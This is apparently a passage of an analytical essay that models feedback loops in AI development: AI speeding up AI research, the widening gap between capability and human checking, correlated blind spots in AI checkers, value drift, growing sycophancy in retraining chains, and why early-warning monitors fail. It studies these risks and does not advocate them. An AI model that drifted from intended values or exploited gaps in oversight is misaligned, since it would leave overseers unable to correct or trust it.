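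Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The threshold is met when progress is, or seems likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues that METR's findings imply Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR separately judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

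### From a speed-up to an explosion

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, and the causes multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

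Some of their reasons don't depend on ε being positive. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress, with no further acceleration, suggests that such AI will probably arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives a date of mid-2028.

Predicting what happens after that requires knowing ε, and two measurements of the speed-up are not enough to estimate it. In the growth equation, when ε is positive, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line, and A becomes unbounded when that reciprocal reaches zero. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their model with a speed-up from AI of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. A straight line through the reciprocals of those numbers reaches zero in early 2028. If the true figure for May was 1.0, the line reaches zero in mid-2027, and if it was 1.4, in early 2029. The speed-up could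 also stay at 1.7.

A bottleneck could cause it to level off. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent a fifth of their time waiting for experiments, and that AI shortens only the other four fifths. If AI multiplies research labor by m, the speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/m)

which never exceeds 5. A speed-up of 1.7 then requires about 2.1 times as much labor, compared with 1.7 times if there were no waiting. With 20 times as much labor, the two cases give speed-ups of 4.2 and 20. They look similar today but have very different futures.

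For a given overall speed-up, evidence that AI greatly increases research labor can also be evidence of a tighter bottleneck. If AI already multiplied labor by 4 but research sped up by a factor of only 1.7, waiting would have to account for 45% of the original time, and no amount of extra labor could raise the speed-up above about 2.2. Measurements of AI's help with coding vary too much to settle how much AI increases labor. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, cites an average multiplier of 4 from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, but 1.04 to 1.2 from a METR study. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

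Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He considers METR's findings strong evidence about the first stage and weaker evidence about the other two. They count against the most extreme version of the computing bottleneck, in which extra labor barely helps unless growth in computing power also accelerates, but they do not test a more moderate version, in which computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers without more computing power could not discover or use them. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that "it could still go either way".

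### Evidence from elsewhere

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

AI may be contributing even if growth is not accelerating. If ideas are getting harder to find, growth would slow without extra help, and AI may be supplying just enough to keep it constant, which would correspond to an ε of about zero.

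In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. His statement is compatible with the October report if AI helps with many steps without making the whole process faster. It could also reflect a change between October and November. A faster release schedule is weak evidence of such a change, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

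AI agents still seem weak at inventing new methods, which is an important part of research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could match the gains from a training technique that people had published in a paper the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of those gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and agents could speed up research considerably by doing other tasks. But the result suggests that an equation in which AI supplies all the research effort doesn't yet describe any laboratory.

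### When capability outgrows checking

Faster research also affects whether people can keep AI systems aligned. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check widens.

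Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something that people must continually maintain. AI systems face more pressure to drift from what people intend as the gap widens between what the systems can do and what people can check. Any fixed amount of human oversight has a limit below which people can keep systems aligned. Above that limit, alignment decays unless people find more effective ways to oversee the systems. Companies may still cross the limit, because they gain from deploying unchecked systems while others bear part of the risk.

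Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the checkers have the same blind spots as the systems they check, even though the checkers improve along with those systems.

A simplified version, which is not from their paper, shows how much this matters. Let x be the deviation from what people intend, with x never below zero. Capability pushes x up by A units a year, and people can remove 10 units a year. AI checkers could remove another 1.2A if they had no blind spots in common with the systems they check, but a fraction ρ of the faults escapes them:

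dx/dt = A − 10 − 1.2(1 − ρ)A

Without AI checkers, the frontier is at A = 10. With checkers and ρ = 0, there is no frontier, because corrections always exceed the push. With ρ = 0.56, the checkers remove only 0.53A and the frontier is at about A = 21. The table combines these results with the growth equation, starting from A = 1 with g = 1.

| ε | Months to the frontier without AI checkers | Months with AI checkers | Months gained |
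|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| 0 | 28 | 37 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 27 | 5 |

The AI checkers double the capability that people can safely oversee, but they postpone reaching that limit by much less when growth accelerates. Developers who assumed that the checkers' errors were independent would expect never to reach the limit. Faster growth would also make any delay in correction more harmful.

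The only measured number in this version is 0.56, the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of three leading models. They measured it on comparisons of ordinary answers, not on faults in AI research. The growth rate, the human capacity of 10, the factor of 1.2 and the assumption that pressure rises in proportion to A are all invented.

Catalini and colleagues' model is also theoretical. They assume that the cost of automation falls exponentially and that human checking is limited, and no one seems to have measured how fast the pressure to drift rises with capability. METR's findings broadly support the first assumption but do not establish that the fall is exponential.

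People's capacity to oversee AI may not stay constant either. Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink, because people become expert checkers by doing routine work that AI will take over, and because experts help train their replacements by recording what they know. But investment in training people and in better monitoring tools could increase it. Successor systems that acted to preserve their overseers' values would also reduce the amount of oversight people need to provide.

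If companies deploy work that nobody has properly checked, their measured output can rise even when some of that work doesn't do what people wanted. Estimates of A based on that output would then be too high. This problem affects METR's evidence less because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, but that also makes the evidence less informative about research whose quality is hard to judge.

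## When local analysis gives the wrong answer about long-run drift

Capability growth is the only one of the eight loops with no obvious resting level. The other seven have one, at least in theory, but the multiplier at that level is often a poor predictor of the loop's state at the fiftieth generation.

| Loop | State | Outside signal | Local analysis | Over many rounds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
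| One model retrained on its own outputs | Parameters or output distribution | Real data | Stable if every round includes some real data | Sampling error keeps the model scattered around the fixed point; without real data, variety disappears | Theorems for simple models, image experiments |
| Several models sharing outputs | Parameters of all the models | Each model's real data | Stable if amplification around the network is low enough | Models become alike; deviations can grow before they shrink; competing learners can become chaotic | Local theorems, small experiments |
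| Training on what a scorer prefers | Output distribution | Real data, human choices | Any output the scorer favors grows from a tiny share | Only favorites survive, whether or not they are good | Theorems for ideal learners, experiments of up to 500 rounds |
| Traits passed on by fine-tuning | Strength of the trait in tests | Usually none | Multiplier near 1 for imitation, above 1 for some preference training | Mostly persistence or slow decay; sometimes growth to an extreme | Experiments, a theorem for Bayesian learners |
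| Amplification and corrigible successors | Error rate, or distance from the overseer's preferences | The overseer's judgment | Stable if the system or its overseer corrects enough errors | Unknown | Arguments, simulations |
| Nested oversight | Chance that the overseer is still trustworthy | Outside review and repair | Stable, but at certain failure if nobody repairs | Depends on whether risk keeps falling or repair continues | Probability theory, tests of single steps |
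| Feedback control of values | Distance from the target | Tests of behavior | Stable for moderate corrections, even with a biased test | Settles at the wrong value if tests are biased; unmeasured traits drift | A theorem about observed violations, arguments about values |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Capability | Results of experiments | Today's growth rate does not reveal the exponent | Growth slows, stays exponential or accelerates | Economic models, measurements at a few companies |

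Some of these mismatches have causes that appeared in earlier examples: a finite basin of attraction, growth before decay, or a stable resting point at a bad value. Explaining the others requires more theory.

### Multipliers of exactly 1

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies judging a system near a fixed point by its Jacobian, provided that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a real part of zero in continuous time, or an absolute value of exactly 1 in a loop that runs in rounds. The condition for rounds excludes −1 and some complex numbers as well as 1. The version for rounds also requires the loop map to be invertible near the fixed point, although a spectral radius below 1 proves local stability without this.

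When the condition fails, higher-order terms determine the outcome, as they did for x′ = x − x³ and x′ = x + x³ in the first section. The center manifold theorem makes those terms easier to find by showing that nearby states quickly approach a curve that runs along the neutral direction, so only motion along that curve affects the long-run outcome. Hobden and colleagues apply the theorem to systems about to lose their equilibrium.

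Even favorable higher-order terms protect a loop only weakly. In the first of those loops, a deviation of 0.1 takes about 150 rounds to halve and another 600 to halve again. A constant push of 0.001 moves its resting point to 0.1, compared with only 0.002 for a loop with a multiplier of 0.5.

Nobody seems to have measured these terms for the neutral directions in AI loops. An experimenter could start chains with different strengths of a trait and check whether each chain loses the same fraction of it per generation. This would take many repetitions, because in Roe and colleagues' experiments two extra training examples could turn growth into decay.

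### A training recipe that changes between rounds

Checking every round separately can miss growth that builds up across rounds. Let m be a model's error and s its scorer's error, and suppose that developers alternate between two recipes. In the first, they train the model on the scorer's judgments, which doubles the error it inherits, and replace the scorer with a clean one. In the second, they train a scorer on the model in the same way and replace the model. The Jacobians are

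A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Both recipes have a spectral radius of 0, the most stable value possible, and repeating either one removes every error within two rounds. But if developers alternate them, starting with m = 0 and s = 1, the error becomes 2 in the model, 4 in the scorer, 8 in the model and 16 in the scorer, quadrupling every two rounds.

This problem also arises in other engineered feedback systems. *Memory as transformation* (2026) describes an audio system whose feedback matrix changes while it runs. The system keeps the matrix's spectral radius below 0.99 at every moment. The paper calls this only a heuristic safeguard, although it worked in all 45 sessions.

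A sound test must cover the recipes together. If every recipe shrinks every deviation by at least some fixed fraction, measured in the same units throughout, the recipes are safe in any order. Here each recipe can double a deviation, so they fail this test. One can also calculate the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average of the logarithm of growth per round, from the product of all the Jacobians. Here it is ln 2, which is positive, so deviations grow. Durstewitz and colleagues note that researchers commonly simulate at least 1,000 steps to estimate such long-run quantities, far more generations than any AI company has produced.

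Random variation in the multiplier causes a related problem. If each round multiplies a deviation by 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability, the average deviation falls by 5% per round and the typical one by 16%, but the average squared deviation rises by about 10% because a few chains draw 1.4 unusually often. As with the collapse of variance in a model retrained on its own samples, the typical figure describes most chains, but a developer worried about rare disasters should watch the average squared deviation.

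### Equilibria that disappear

A fixed point can also vanish because conditions change slowly. The standard example in continuous time is

dx/dt = μ + x²

where μ stands for some slowly moving condition, such as the share of synthetic text on the web. When μ is negative, there is a stable equilibrium at −√(−μ) and an unstable one at +√(−μ), which marks the edge of the basin. The two meet at μ = 0 and disappear in a fold bifurcation. The amplification loop with majority voting lost its low error rate in this way when the new error per distillation rose from 1% to 2%.

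Past that point, x rises without limit, but it can take a long time to pass through the region where the equilibrium used to be. The passage takes about 31 time units at μ = 0.01 and about 314 at μ = 0.0001.

Slower recovery from disturbances, called critical slowing down, may give warning before the equilibrium vanishes. Deviations from the equilibrium decay at the rate 2√(−μ), so the recovery time rises from 0.5 at μ = −1 to 5 at μ = −0.01 and 50 at μ = −0.0001. Under random disturbances, this slowing usually makes fluctuations larger and successive states more alike. In a loop that runs in rounds, the correlation between successive states equals the multiplier a, which approaches 1.

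This sign is hard to use when the record is short. The standard error of the estimated correlation is about √((1 − a²)/n), where a is the true multiplier and n is the number of generations. With a = 0.8 and n = 10, it is 0.19, too large to confidently distinguish 0.8 from 0.95.

Longer records have problems too. Lohmann, who studies climate tipping points such as a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation, describes several of these problems in *Predicting tipping points* (2026).

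When a parameter changes quickly, the warning can come too late to be useful. Lohmann simulated a fold 10,000 times while moving μ steadily past the critical value. The variance and correlation across the simulations rose sharply only long after the equilibrium had disappeared. The signal was even weaker when estimated from a single record, which is all an observer of the real climate has.

A system can also tip while its equilibrium still exists, if the equilibrium moves too quickly for the state to follow. In the cubic loop from the first section, x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, the state eventually falls out of the basin if the resting point moves by more than about 0.19 per round, even though the basin never narrows and the multiplier at the resting point is always 0.5. AI developers who change their targets or methods with every generation could cause this kind of failure without any test of local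 stability detecting it.

Whether a warning sign appears also depends on what is measured. Recovery slows only in certain directions, and in several climate models the strength of the Atlantic circulation shows no warning sign before the circulation collapses. Other measurements can become more variable for unrelated reasons. In some of the preference-trained chains that Roe and colleagues studied, the models' answers became less predictable as the trait grew, then more predictable in chains that lost coherence. A monitor that checked only for rising variability would have missed the second change.

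Where the system will go next, and whether the change will be large, also can't be predicted from slowing recovery alone. Predicting this requires a detailed model of the whole system, which early-warning methods were supposed to make unnecessary. Lohmann calls this a catch-22. He adds that climate scientists cannot check their methods against earlier collapses of the same kind. People who monitor AI development have the same difficulty.

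### When local analysis is too pessimistic

Local analysis can also predict a runaway that never happens. The best evidence comes from a faster loop inside a single training run, in which the state is the model's weights w and each round is one step of gradient descent:

w′ = w − η∇L(w)

In gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS in a direction where the loss has curvature S. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights should swing back and forth more and more widely.

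Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. In one network with η = 0.01, the swings grew as local analysis predicts after the curvature passed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run despite temporary increases.

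A cubic term explains the recovery. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, let x be the displacement in the direction of greatest curvature and y the amount by which that curvature exceeds 2/η. They derived approximately

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x
y′ = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α measures how fast training raises the curvature and β how strongly the swings reduce it. While x is small, y rises. Once y is positive, x grows, and when the size of x passes √(2α/β), the curvature starts to fall. After y drops below zero, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. In a continuous-time approximation, a certain combination of x and y stays constant, which keeps both within bounds. Meanwhile, the model continues to improve in other directions.

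A simpler example uses the loss Sw²/2 − Qw⁴/4 from *Rod Flow* (2026). With η = 1, S = 2.1 and Q = 1, the loop map is w′ = −1.1w + w³. The multiplier at 0 is −1.1, so small deviations grow, but only until w alternates between about 0.32 and −0.32. If |w| starts above 1.45, the same cubic term makes it grow without limit. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) shows more generally that if the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic around the minimum, large steps can cause oscillation or chaos but not unlimited growth.

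*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the self-stabilization theory to training on random batches of data. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that earlier explanations are themselves local, because they describe what happens near the threshold but not why training moves towards it from an arbitrary start.

Language models show the same discrepancy. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training. The real training remained stable, but the simulation diverged at every learning rate because the approximation curved downwards in some directions.

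With the downward curvature compensated for, one simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Many checkpoints were similarly close to the threshold, but those from small-batch runs or after a large enough cut in the learning rate were not. Higher-order terms did not make every learning rate harmless, since the final loss was worse at the highest peak rate, which was about ten times the estimated critical value.

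For a chain of models, a spectral radius above 1 therefore means that the fixed point is unstable, but not that deviations grow forever. Fourteen competing learners behaved chaotically, but their weights stayed between 0 and 1. Some traits in preference-trained chains grew until they leveled off at an extreme. This is less reassuring than the result for gradient descent, where the loss kept falling, because a model with the maximum sycophancy score of 100 is still a bad model.

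### Tools that cover a whole region

A Lyapunov function is the most direct way to prove long-run convergence. One follows from the result of Ferbach and colleagues that selection by a fixed scorer keeps raising the average of e^r, where r is the reward. If r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach, the quantity

V = e^(r*) − E[e^r]

falls every round and approaches zero, however far the first model is from the scorer's favorites. No such function can exist for a loop that returns to an earlier state, like the policy that alternated between padding and flattery, because V would have to be lower than it was at the same state before.

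Contraction also gives a speed of convergence and rules out a second resting state, but it requires stronger conditions on the loop. Researchers have proved it for performative prediction when the model only weakly influences its data, and for some idealized language models that always train on enough real text. For generative models, Bertrand and colleagues proved only a local theorem, though they suspect that further assumptions would relate the size of the neighborhood where it holds to the quality of the initial model. Ferbach and colleagues later allowed larger shares of synthetic data when the best possible model closely matches the real data, but their result is also local.

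An invariant set is a region that the loop cannot leave once inside. It is often easier to find than a Lyapunov function, but the loop may still cycle or wander within it. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how common any output can become when curated outputs are mixed with enough real data. That limit defines an invariant set. The guarantee on observed violations in the section on feedback control relies on a similar limit, because the level of caution there could never rise far above a fixed maximum.

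An invariant set can also be used to prove that a fixed point exists. If the set is closed, bounded and convex and the loop map is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point in the set. This kind of argument could prove the existence of the fixed point that *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* assumes for its networks of models.

A random loop may keep moving between states even as the probability of being in each state converges. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If it has finitely many states, can reach every state from every other and does not cycle, it approaches a single long-run distribution from any start. For Griffiths and Kalish's chain of Bayesian learners, this distribution is the prior. Nested oversight with repair also has a single long-run distribution. These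 results require the same transition probabilities in every round, so changing the training recipe can invalidate them. Whether repeatedly retrained diffusion models have a long-run distribution is still an open question.

Nobody has applied any of these tools to corrigibility in real AI systems. Constructing a Lyapunov function would require a reliable measure of distance from corrigibility, which researchers don't yet have. The growth equation for capability has no bounded invariant set containing today's systems when its exponent is positive, so any bound on capability would have to come from limits the equation leaves out.
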